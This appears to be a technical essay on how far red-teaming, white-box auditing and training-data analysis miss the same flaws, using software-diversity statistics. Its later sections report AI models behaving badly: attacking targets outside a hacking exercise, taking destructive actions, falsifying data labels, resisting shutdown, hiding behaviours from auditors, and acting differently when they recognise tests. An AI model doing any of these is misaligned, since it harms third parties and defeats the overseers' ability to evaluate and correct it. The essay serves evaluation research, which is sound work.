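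Two methods can have equal single miss rates without being equally good to repeat. Red-teaming and the similar method each miss 40% of flaws. If two teams used the similar method, both would miss 20% of flaws, but if one team used each method, both would miss 22%. The similar method's difficulty varies less between flaws, so a second team using it duplicates less of the first team's work. An evaluator who looked only at the single miss rates would choose the mixed pair and do slightly worse.

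Littlewood and colleagues suggest deliberately creating indifference, by adjusting effort until the two same-method pairs perform equally well. In the railway experiment, testers could examine more cases until two testers found as many faults as two readers. A mixed pair would then be better than either same-method pair, with no need to estimate the covariance. A developer might similarly give white-box auditors more hours until two auditing teams matched two red teams. This only works if the developer can score each method on flaws like the ones that matter.

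The harm that flaws do also matters, because methods that find many flaws may be finding mostly unimportant ones. In their review of software diversity, Littlewood and colleagues cite a large set of problem reports from IBM systems. A third of the faults found were of the rarest kind, which caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Removing one of these faults would have done almost nothing for reliability.

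Weighting flaws by harm leaves the formulas unchanged, but it can change the best plan. Suppose that the flaws that are hard for red-teaming cause 90% of the expected harm in the example. Red-teaming then leaves 64% of the harm undetected, and the weaker method leaves 36%. One team of each leaves about 20%, while two teams using the weaker method leave 16%. The mixed pair was much better when every flaw counted equally, but it is now worse than two teams using the weaker method. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, plans that find equal numbers of flaws don't necessarily prevent equal harm. The developer therefore has to decide whether to count flaws or harm before dividing the budget.

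### Why not spend everything on the strongest method?

Although red-teaming finds 60% of flaws and the weaker method only 40%, a developer with two teams would find more flaws by using both methods. Red-teaming is the better choice for the first team, provided that every flaw counts equally. But the second team only adds something by finding flaws that the first team missed, and the weaker method would find 62.5% of those, compared with 37.5% for another red team.

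Most software testers know from experience that a method finds fewer new faults the longer they use it. Littlewood and colleagues think this is why testers eventually switch to another method, hoping it will find a different class of faults. In the example, it is best to switch right after the first team. With money for three teams, the best plan is one red team and two teams using the weaker method, which gives a joint miss rate of 0.072. The rate would be 0.078 with two red teams and one team using the weaker method, and 0.172 with three red teams.

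The objection can still be right in two situations. One is when the second method misses too many flaws. Suppose it misses every flaw that is easy for red-teaming and 60% of the hard ones. Its misses have negative covariance with red-teaming's because it does relatively well on the hard flaws, but one team of each would miss 26% of all flaws, slightly more than the 25% that two red teams miss. If it missed less than about 57% of the hard flaws, it would be a better addition than a second red team, even though it never found an easy flaw.

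The other situation is that the second method costs much more, as white-box auditing might. If one team using this weaker method costs as much as two red teams, the developer can pair it with one red team, for a miss rate of 0.15, or hire three red teams, for a miss rate of 0.172, and should still choose the pair. If it costs as much as three red teams, the alternative is four red teams, which are the better choice because their miss rate is 0.12.

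Forced diversity can also have hidden drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used different software versions on several of its airliners, but Boeing decided against this for its 777. It reasoned that keeping the software teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. An AI developer that forbids its evaluators to talk to the people who trained the model might lose information in the same way.

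### Insurance against choosing the wrong method

The example assumes that the developer knows how well each method works, which it usually doesn't before evaluating a new model. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) considers a manager who has to decide at the start of a project whether two software teams should use different processes. Process A produces a faulty program less often than process B, but the manager may not know which process is A.

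Let q_B be the probability that process B produces a faulty program, and k × q_B the probability for process A, where k is between 0 and 1. Popov and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the pair fails whenever both programs are faulty. Under this assumption, if the manager requires one program from each process, the pair fails with probability k × q_B².

Without such a rule, each team chooses process A with some probability α. A team then produces a faulty program with probability (αk + 1 − α) × q_B, and the pair's worst case is the square of that. Forcing the teams to differ gives a lower worst case whenever

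α < 1 / (1 + √k)

If teams choose at random (α = 0.5), forcing them to use different processes is never worse. If A is ten times better than B, leaving the choice to the teams is better only when they choose A more than 76% of the time. Teams that usually choose the better process can therefore still do worse than a forced pair, because sometimes both choose the worse one.

The possible gains are also larger than the possible losses over most of the range. If A is ten times better than B and 90% of teams would otherwise choose B, forcing diversity cuts the worst-case risk to about an eighth. If 90% would otherwise choose A, it raises that risk, but less than threefold.

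The exception is when the manager knows which process is better. Two programs from A then have a worst-case risk of k² × q_B², which is one tenth of the forced pair's when k is 0.1. Popov and colleagues call this a dilemma, because the manager would give up the hope that different processes produce different faults. The result also requires that the teams work independently and that the pair succeeds if either program does.

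This result transfers well to evaluation. Suppose two firms each toss a coin to choose between method A and method B. Each firm then misses flaw i with a probability halfway between θ_A(i) and θ_B(i), and the probability that both miss it is the square of that. This square is never smaller than θ_A(i) × θ_B(i), the probability that both miss the flaw when one firm must use A and the other B. In the example, two firms that toss coins between red-teaming and the weaker method would both miss a flaw with an average probability of 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a forced pair. This comparison doesn't need the worst-case assumption.

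Popov and colleagues also give an example in which forcing helped without achieving its main purpose. They compared C and Pascal programs that solved the same mathematical problem, leaving out those that failed on more than 1% of inputs. Of these, 45 of the 217 C programs and 3 of the 29 Pascal programs were faulty. When they paired programs without regard to language, 2.3% of the pairs had a failure in common, compared with 1.6% when each pair had one program in each language.

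The improvement came from Pascal's lower fault rate, and requiring one program in each language put a Pascal program in every pair. The faults did not become more different. When both programs in a pair were faulty, they never failed on the same input in 40% of unforced pairs but only 24% of forced pairs. Only three Pascal programs were faulty, so these percentages could easily have been different.

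### What different teams still share

So far the two teams have influenced each other in no way, and nothing has influenced both. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, consider this unlikely in practice. Besides corrections to the specification, teams may share a deadline or a set of test cases. Salako and Strigini call such things common influences and add a term for them to the formula:

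P(both teams miss) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[Cov(θ_A, θ_B given the flaw)]

The last term measures how much shared circumstances make a particular flaw harder or easier for both teams to find. Suppose a red team and a white-box auditor both have to finish before a model's release, which is equally likely to be early or late. Each team independently misses a certain flaw with probability 0.2 if the release is late and 0.6 if it is early, so each misses it 40% of the time overall. If the teams had independent deadlines with the same odds, both would miss the flaw with probability 0.16. Because they share one deadline, that probability is the average of 0.04 and 0.36, which is 0.20, even though they use different methods.

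Salako and Strigini prove that, if two teams work in the same way, replacing an influence they share with a separate version for each never makes the expected result worse. For example, a manager could draw a separate set of test cases for each team instead of one set for both. If the teams work differently, this still holds as long as the influence affects both in the same direction, as a deadline would. Salako and Strigini also extend the rule about mixed pairs to teams with common influences. If a pair of teams using method A would do as well as a pair using method B, a pair with one of each will do at least as well.

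The manager has to change only the sharing. Cancelling a shared round of tests altogether might make both programs worse. Likewise, a developer that tries to keep evaluators independent by no longer telling them how it trained the model could make each of them miss more. Salako and Strigini therefore argue against treating complete isolation and no diversity as the only options.

A shared influence can even help if it makes the teams different. Suppose each of two red teams has time to test half of the subjects on which a model might misbehave, and finds every flaw in that half. If they choose their subjects separately at random, both miss a given flaw with probability 0.25. If the developer tells the second team to take the half that the first team left out, together they find every flaw, even though they are no longer independent. Coordinating the teams this way goes against the usual advice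 to keep evaluators from knowing about each other's work, and the benefit depends on the first team covering its half properly.

Salako and Strigini warn that when their conditions do not hold, forcing diversity does not guarantee a better average result than two isolated teams using the same process. Their rules also give only the direction of an improvement, so experiments are needed to measure its size.

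### Averages, particular pairs and votes

Like Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, these formulas describe averages, and particular pairs can differ widely. Popov and colleagues reanalysed Knight and Leveson's programs by pairing each of the nine from the University of Virginia with each of the 18 from the University of California at Irvine. The average pair failed about 30 times as often as independence would predict, but about 1/64 as often as the average single program. Only 36 of the 162 pairs had positively correlated failures. In 54 pairs both programs were faulty but never failed together, and in the remaining 72 at least one program never failed, so the 36 pairs accounted for all the joint failures behind the poor average.

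Salako and Strigini write that one can say very little beforehand about a specific pair of programs. Similarly, a covariance estimated from many earlier audits would be a reason to choose two methods, but it would not show that two particular firms had covered each other's blind spots on a particular model.

Littlewood notes that the mixed design is best only for someone who does not know which conditions the system will face. An evaluator who already suspects a particular flaw may do better to apply the strongest method against it twice. In the example, two red teams miss a flaw that is easy for red teams with probability 0.01, whereas a red team and a team using the mirror-image method miss it with probability 0.07. The case for mixing methods is therefore strongest for flaws that nobody has thought of yet.

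Finally, the results assume that one team's finding is enough. A developer worried about false alarms might act only when at least two of three teams report a flaw. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in such two-out-of-three systems, except under conditions that nobody can check in practice. In an extreme case, suppose there are three equally common kinds of flaw, and each of three methods always finds a different kind and never the others. If one report is enough, three teams using different methods catch every flaw, while three teams using the same method catch only a third. If two reports are required, the teams using the same method still catch a third, but the teams using different methods catch none, because only one team reports each flaw.

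Mixing methods can also make a vote miss fewer flaws. If red-teaming works as in the example, a vote among three red teams misses 41% of flaws, slightly more than a single red team. Replacing one of the three with a team that uses the mirror-image method reduces this to 33%. Whether different methods help a vote depends on how much their findings overlap, and a developer who requires agreement needs some overlap for true findings to be accepted.

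## How to measure the overlap between evaluations

The covariance between two methods shows whether they tend to miss the same flaws, but a figure such as 0.09 is hard to interpret by itself. Statisticians and engineers have more readable measures of overlap, and each answers a slightly different question. Evaluators can calculate all of them by planting flaws and recording which team missed which. In the last section's example, a red team misses 40% of flaws. Two red teams searching for 100 planted flaws would, on average, get these results:

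| | Second team misses | Second team finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team misses | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| First team finds | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

### The correlation between misses

The coefficient φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, here whether each team missed a flaw. If p_A and p_B are the single miss rates and P is the joint miss rate, then

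φ = (P − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

The numerator is the covariance, and the denominator rescales it so that φ lies between −1 and 1. When each method misses 40% of flaws, the denominator is 0.24. Two red teams with a joint miss rate of 0.25 therefore have φ = (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.24 = 0.375. Red-teaming and the similar method have a joint miss rate of 0.22, so φ is 0.25. Red-teaming and the mirror-image method have a joint miss rate of 0.07, so φ is −0.375.

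φ can only reach 1 if the two miss rates are equal, as Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, explain. Two teams cannot both miss more flaws than the better team misses alone. If p_A is the smaller miss rate, the ceiling is

φ_max = √(p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A)))

Suppose red-teaming misses 40% of flaws and a better method misses 10%. The highest possible φ between their misses is 0.41, which occurs when red-teaming misses everything the better method misses. For two methods that each miss 40%, the same φ would mean a moderate overlap.

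Some researchers therefore divide φ by its ceiling. Olivier and Bell mention warnings against this when the two rates are far apart, and they prefer the odds ratio, which has no ceiling. In the table above, the odds that the second team misses a flaw are 25 to 15 if the first team missed it and 15 to 45 if the first team found it. The odds ratio is therefore 5. It would be 1 if the misses were unrelated.

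### The beta factor

Engineers who study common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once, usually measure them with the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that come from causes which also disable its backups. For example, suppose two red teams record the model's answers with the same program, which loses the answers that would reveal 20% of the flaws. Both teams miss those flaws, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each team then misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40 of all flaws, and both miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25² = 0.25. Half of each team's misses come from the program, so the beta factor is 0.5.

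The beta factor shows how much adding teams can help while the common cause remains. A third team with the same program would lower the joint miss rate to 0.21, and adding more teams could never bring it below 0.20. Replacing the program would lower the rate to about 0.06 with only two teams.

For very reliable parts, engineers can estimate the beta factor by dividing the joint failure rate by the single failure rate, because independent failures almost never coincide. This does not work for evaluations that miss many flaws. Dividing 0.25 by 0.40 gives 0.625 instead of the correct 0.5, and even two teams with unrelated misses would get 0.40 instead of 0. The beta factor also cannot describe a pair like red-teaming and the mirror-image method, whose misses coincide less often than independent misses would.

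### The effective sample size

Statisticians often ask how many uncorrelated measurements would be as informative as a set of correlated ones. If n evaluators' errors have an average correlation ρ (rho) between pairs, the answer is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n uncorrelated errors divides their variance by n. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Two red teams whose errors have a correlation of 0.375 therefore have an effective sample size of 2 / 1.375, or about 1.5. As more red teams with the same correlation are added, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.7.

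*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an error was any answer that differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar models could not raise the figure above about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judges that differed in model or prompt and found them equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

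In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. But Hossain and colleagues found no consistent advantage from using different families. The correlation between errors was 0.19 higher within families than across them on one of their two datasets, but 0.08 lower on the other.

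A panel's effective sample size is a poor guide to how well it performs. On another set of sentence pairs, Kohli's panel had an effective size of 2.35 judges and chose the right answer 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for its best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* had a similar effective size but outperformed each of its members.

Effective sample size is also the wrong measure when one report of a flaw is enough, because the formula applies to averages. The eleven red teams in the example have an effective sample size of 2.3, but together they miss only 1% of flaws. It would take five teams with unrelated misses to do as well.

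### The multiplication-equivalent count

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, introduces a measure that fits this situation better. It takes the observed joint miss rate and gives the number of independent checks that would produce it:

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the methods' individual miss rates, which for two methods is the square root of their product. The formula gives the power to which g must be raised to equal the joint miss rate. Two methods with unrelated misses always score 2. Ecologists similarly express a community's diversity as the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse.

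In the example, g is 0.40 whenever both methods miss 40% of flaws, and ln(0.40) is −0.916. For two red teams, ln(0.25) is −1.386, so n_mult is 1.386 / 0.916, or about 1.5. The table compares the measures for all pairs with these single miss rates.

| Pair | Joint miss rate | φ | Beta factor | n_eff | n_mult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red teams | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Red-teaming and similar method | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
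| Unrelated misses | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Red-teaming and mirror-image method | 0.07 | −0.375 | none | 3.2 | 2.9 |

For larger groups, n_mult and the effective sample size differ. Kohli's nine models all got the same 51 of 1,000 questions wrong, when we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. Combined with each model's error rate, this gives an n_mult of about 2.6, while the effective sample size is 2.2.

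Like φ, n_mult needs a reference point when miss rates differ. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest single miss rate, so n_mult cannot fall below the logarithm of that smallest rate divided by ln(g). If red-teaming misses 40% of flaws and a better method misses 10%, g is 0.20 and the floor is 1.43. At that floor, red-teaming finds nothing the better method missed, but a reader who saw only the count might conclude that it adds almost half an independent check. Yang therefore reports the floor next to every count.

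On a set of labelled cases, Yang found that two language-model judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while a rule-based check plus one judge was equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

The count has no exact value if the methods together catch every flaw, because the joint miss rate is then zero, and zero has no logarithm. This can easily happen in a small test. If two teams together find all 20 planted flaws, the standard 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate still extends to about 17%, slightly more than the 16% expected if their misses were unrelated. Finding all 20 therefore does not prove that the methods overlap less than independent ones would.

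### Why solo accuracy does not predict what a method adds

Evaluators usually report how well a method works alone. But in the last section, the method with the worse solo score was a better addition to a red team than a second red team was.

Improving one method may do little to reduce the joint miss rate. Suppose the second red team gets better and misses 35% of flaws instead of 40%. If it does this by finding every easy flaw, the joint miss rate falls only from 25% to 24.5%, because the first team already found 90% of the easy flaws. If it instead lowers its miss rate on hard flaws from 70% to 60%, the joint rate falls to 21.5%. Its solo miss rate is 35% in both cases, so a developer comparing only solo scores could not tell which improvement reduces the joint rate more.

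n_mult does not settle the matter either, because it measures independence and largely ignores quality. When the second team learns to find every easy flaw, n_mult falls from 1.51 to 1.43 although the pair has become slightly better. A nearly useless check can have a high count too. If a check finds 5% of flaws purely by chance, its misses are unrelated to red-teaming's, so the pair counts as two independent checks. But adding it only lowers the joint miss rate from 0.40 to 0.38. The floor for this pair is 1.89, which warns the reader that the count could hardly have been lower. To choose a second method, a developer needs to know what share of the first method's misses it finds.

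### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism?

The example now has two explanations for the same joint miss rate of 0.25. In the original version, half of the flaws are hard for any red team, and the teams do not affect each other. In the second version, the teams share a faulty recording program that loses answers at random, so they fail together even though no flaw is harder than any other. In both versions, each team misses 40% of the flaws and both teams miss the same 25%, so the table of 100 flaws, φ, n_eff and n_mult are identical.

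If a faulty program made the red teams miss flaws, the developer should replace it, but if some flaws are hard for red teams to find, only a different method or many more teams will find them. Repeating the audits with new teams could help to tell which explanation is true. If some flaws are hard to find, the new teams will mostly miss the same ones as before, whereas a program that fails at random will make them miss different ones.

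This test fails if the program always loses the same answers, for example those in Russian. Flaws that appear only in Russian will then be hard to find in every audit, and the test can't distinguish them from flaws that are hard to find for other reasons. The developer would have to change the program and see whether the teams now find the Russian-only flaws.

Researchers sometimes try to separate the two causes by estimating how hard each case is. Kohli sorted questions into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, then simulated models that voted independently within each group. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, but the real one only 72%. Difficulty explained 6.8% of this gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten, and Kohli attributes the rest to dependence between the models. But questions within one group can still vary in difficulty, and questions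 that divide people are not necessarily the ones that are hard for language models. Both problems would make difficulty appear to explain less of the gap than it does.

Yang instead estimates a case's difficulty from how many other checks miss it, leaving out the two being compared. This is closer to the difficulty that matters, but it can err in the opposite direction. If the other checks depend on the same faulty tool as those two, the cases they miss because of the tool will look difficult, and the overlap will be wrongly attributed to difficulty.

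### How many planted flaws are enough?

Suppose an evaluator knows that each of two teams misses 40% of flaws and wants to find out whether both teams miss 25% of flaws or the 16% expected if their misses are unrelated. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. With this test, the evaluator would wrongly find excess overlap at most 5% of the time if the true rate is 16%, and would detect it 80% of the time if the true rate is 25%.

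With n planted flaws, the observed joint miss rate typically varies around its true value by √(P(1 − P)/n). This is 0.367/√n if the true rate is 0.16 and 0.433/√n if it is 0.25. The result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 of these units above 0.16. For 80% power, that threshold must lie 0.84 units below 0.25. The two distances have to add up to the difference between the rates:

0.09 = (1.96 × 0.367 + 0.84 × 0.433) / √n = 1.083 / √n

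So √n is 12.03 and n is 144.8, which means 145 planted flaws.

An evaluator who uses the whole table needs fewer flaws. A sample with unusually many hard flaws raises the single miss rates along with the joint one, and φ corrects for this. The standard chi-squared test, which checks whether a table's rows and columns are related, has a statistic equal to n × φ² (*Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table*). For the same error rates, φ√n has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. With φ = 0.375, that takes about 56 flaws, and the evaluator no longer has to know the single miss rates in advance.

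Smaller overlaps take many more flaws to detect. The similar method's φ of 0.25 takes about 126, even with the whole table. An evaluator would need about 1,600 to show that the similar method's joint miss rate of 0.22 is lower than a second red team's 0.25, if they treated the 0.25 as known and counted only joint misses.

The flaws also have to be independent of each other. The 56 models in *AuditBench* would be just enough for the chi-squared test if each had a different flaw, but they share 14 behaviours, about four models to each. If results for models with the same behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be 56 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 22. With only 14 independent flaws, two red teams with φ = 0.375 would produce a significant result less than a third of the time. Finding no significant overlap in such a test would be weak evidence that the methods were independent.

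Flaws that teams find in real models cannot replace planted ones, because nobody can count the flaws that every team missed. Ecologists and epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate a population's size from overlapping lists of animals or patients. Their method, capture-recapture, assumes that the lists are independent. Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws and two red teams each find 600, of which 450 are the same. Capture-recapture estimates the total as 600 × 600 / 450 = 800. The teams have found 750 different flaws, so the evaluator would conclude that 50 remain, when the true number is 250.

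*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count patients this way, warns of the same underestimate and recommends at least three sources, because data from only two cannot show whether the sources are dependent. A third red team would help, but probably not enough. *Estimation of capture probabilities using generalized estimating equations and mixed effects approaches* cites a proof that when some individuals are harder to catch than others, the data cannot determine the population's size without strong assumptions about how the chance of being caught varies. For AI models, those would be assumptions about how hard the undiscovered flaws are to find.

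## Conditions under which different methods fail together

Evaluators cannot count the flaws in a commercial model that all their methods miss, so they need another way to check the premise that different methods are likely to miss different flaws. They can work out what would make each method fail and whether the same thing would make the others fail too.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) did a similar analysis of techniques for making AI systems safe, rather than for evaluating their safety. They judged which of seven techniques, most of them ways of training a model, would fail under each of seven conditions. One condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. Others are that AI systems collude with each other, that their abilities grow in sudden jumps, and that safety costs more than developers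 are willing to pay.

The most common techniques overlapped the most. Developers usually train models on people's ratings of their answers, which Dung and Mai consider vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Taking the ratings from another AI system instead, or training a strong model on a weaker one's answers, is vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. Dung and Mai think these three techniques overlap because they all fit into the same standard training process. Debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, overlaps much less with representation engineering, which changes a model's activations directly. The only condition that clearly defeats both is a model drawing dangerous lessons from its safety training, which defeats six of the seven techniques.

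Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no failure rates from which to calculate a covariance. It is also inconsistent about one technique, which is marked in the summary table as not prone to deception or collusion but described in the text as possibly prone to both. They exclude safety evaluations. They expect the approaches they left out to be a promising addition because these work so differently, but they did not check whether these approaches also fail differently.

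### What each method assumes

Behavioural testing assumes that the model acts in a test as it would in use, and that the test includes the situation that brings out the flaw. An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), casts doubt on the second assumption. The institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model mostly obeyed the clearer instruction, but a tester who used that wording for 100 runs would have had a 67% chance of seeing no such attacks.

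Red-teaming depends on the team finding, with the resources it has, an attack that gets past whatever hides the flaw. This was easy at first with the model organisms in *AuditBench*, which often readily confessed their hidden behaviours when asked directly. Sheshadri and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they collected red-teaming attempts that had worked and trained the models to give unrevealing answers to them. An attack's success on a model with no training in concealment may therefore be weak evidence that it would work on a model with such training.

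White-box auditing assumes that the flaw leaves a trace in the activations, that the tool picks up the trace, and that the auditor reads it correctly. A June 2026 result supports the first assumption. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. However, Anthropic had already seen the actions. Explaining a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, because the auditor knows where to look.

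Training-data analysis assumes that the flaw comes from data the auditor can see, and that the auditor can connect the flaw to that data. The evidence for this is thin. Ye and colleagues ran the largest test of reading data in advance, using a collection of 6,575 small datasets that each induce one of eight behaviours. One dataset consists of everyday questions, yet a model trained on it answers criticism with repetitive apologies. For 20% of the collection, all three versions of the language model GPT-5.6 that were tested failed to pick the right behaviour from a list of the eight.

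The best model in the smaller comparison with human researchers succeeded in 86% of trials, but it named the intended behaviour in only 57%. Most of its other successes came from answering that the dataset would make a model resist being shut down, which was true of two thirds of the datasets. Some datasets also failed to produce their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, so even a perfect reader of the data could not always predict the result.

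There is even less evidence on tracing a behaviour to its causes. Besides the OLMo 2 case, where removing the examples reduced the behaviour, *LoRIF* (2026) describes a case in the related model OLMo 3. Two methods that estimate each training example's influence on the model gave a high rank to a conversation in which the assistant added a disclaimer and then wrote a discriminatory monologue. A search for similar text did not retrieve it. Because the researchers were looking for examples that the search had missed, the case shows that such examples exist but not how often tracing finds them.

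### Seven conditions

The table lists conditions that could undermine more than one of these methods. An entry is marked "evidence" if a study or documented evaluation bears on it, and "argument" if it rests only on reasoning about how the method works.

| Condition | Behavioural testing | Adversarial red-teaming | White-box auditing | Training-data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | Weaker (conflicting evidence) | Weaker (conflicting evidence) | Can still work (evidence) | Unaffected before training (argument) |
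| The flaw appears only in rare contexts | Weaker (evidence) | Weaker (argument) | Depends on the tool (evidence) | Can still work (evidence) |
| The model does not state its reasons | Weaker (evidence) | Weaker (evidence) | Mixed results (evidence) | Unaffected (argument) |
| Nobody thought of the hypothesis | Weaker (argument) | Weaker (argument) | Depends on the tool (evidence) | Can still work (evidence) |
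| One language model grades or runs every audit | Weaker (evidence) | Weaker (argument) | Weaker (argument) | Weaker (argument) |
| Researchers tuned every method on the same model organisms | Scores mislead (evidence) | Scores mislead (evidence) | Scores mislead (evidence) | Scores mislead (argument) |
| The developer controls all access | Weaker (evidence) | Weaker (evidence) | Often impossible (evidence) | Often impossible (argument) |

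Ten of the 28 entries are supported only by argument, and half of those concern training-data analysis. The entries supported by evidence often depend on one study of a few flaws.

Some flaws are harder to find because the model recognises that it is being tested, because they appear only in rare contexts, or because the model does not state its reasons. These conditions affect the covariance between two methods' difficulties, and a sufficiently different method can avoid their effect. A shared language model, shared model organisms and restricted access result from how people organise the audit. They are common influences in Salako and Strigini's sense, and can affect all four methods at once, however different the methods are.

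### When the model recognises the test

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the same company's older models.

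These scores measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, which they did not test. The real transcripts came from public sources and may differ from a company's traffic.

According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of test samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure was 50.6% with Astra at its maximum reasoning effort. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single training run. The rate may not rise with every model, however. The trade outlet Forkast gave Apollo's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, released between GPT-5.5 and Astra, as 16%, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast's numbers are second-hand and come from a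 different evaluation, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

Models probably recognise tests more often than they say they do. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic described test awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's findings, covers an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, white-box analysis found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test.

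A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens the test only if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI has written that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Some researchers found that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on their behaviour, and others found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

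Apollo was similarly cautious about Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. OpenAI reports that Apollo does not consider such low rates substantial evidence that the model is aligned or misaligned, given the high rate of test awareness and the short time available.

Developers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and Sol write the next turn, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, far less often than in Apollo's evaluation, and Sol's did in 2.8%. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. This difference remained when OpenAI left out every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, so stated recognition does not explain it, though unstated recognition might.

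If a model hides a flaw whenever it recognises a test, a second behavioural tester and a red team will both tend to miss the flaw. A white-box auditor can get around this by adjusting the model's activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews work in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This result comes from one deliberately trained model, and the method requires access to the activations. Reading the data before training does not involve running the model, so there is no test to recognise. Tracing a behaviour back to the data afterwards is more vulnerable to this problem, because somebody first has to observe the behaviour.

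### Flaws that rarely appear

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 that depended on a formatting instruction in the prompt. Standard safety evaluations missed the behaviour because the instruction looked harmless. This is the clearest case of training-data analysis catching what behavioural tests had missed, but it is only one case.

A flaw can also be rare without having a special trigger. Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs, so a tester with only 100 runs, the number Apollo used for Sol, would have an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. A white-box auditor who recorded the activations in the same 100 runs would probably have no falsification to study either. Adding a second method that examines the same runs does not help much unless it can detect the tendency to falsify even when the model behaves well.

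*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a limited number of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. An auditor can then identify a hidden behaviour of that kind without knowing which context triggers it. The paper presents this as a proof of concept and does not establish how often the method misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

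### When the model does not state its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and auditors read it for clues. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured how much an audit depends on this reasoning. They trained versions of a general-purpose language model to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the final answers, so the models were not trained to reveal or hide the bias in their reasoning.

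An investigator agent then audited 163 of these organisms. It saw ten of each organism's answers to cases in which the bias was relevant, and could ask further questions for up to 15 turns. Another language model scored the agent's report from 1 to 5 against the true bias. Wang and colleagues separately measured how often each organism's reasoning openly used the bias when it gave a biased answer. With only black-box access, the agent tended to score higher on organisms whose reasoning did this more often (ρ = +0.79, where +1 would be a perfect correlation).

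The study is correlational, and its 163 organisms have only three biases among them. These biases differed greatly in how easy they were to find, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the biases. The same language model also judged both the reasoning and the agent's reports, so its mistakes could have made the two agree more closely. The agent began with answers that showed the bias, whereas a real auditor would have to find such answers.

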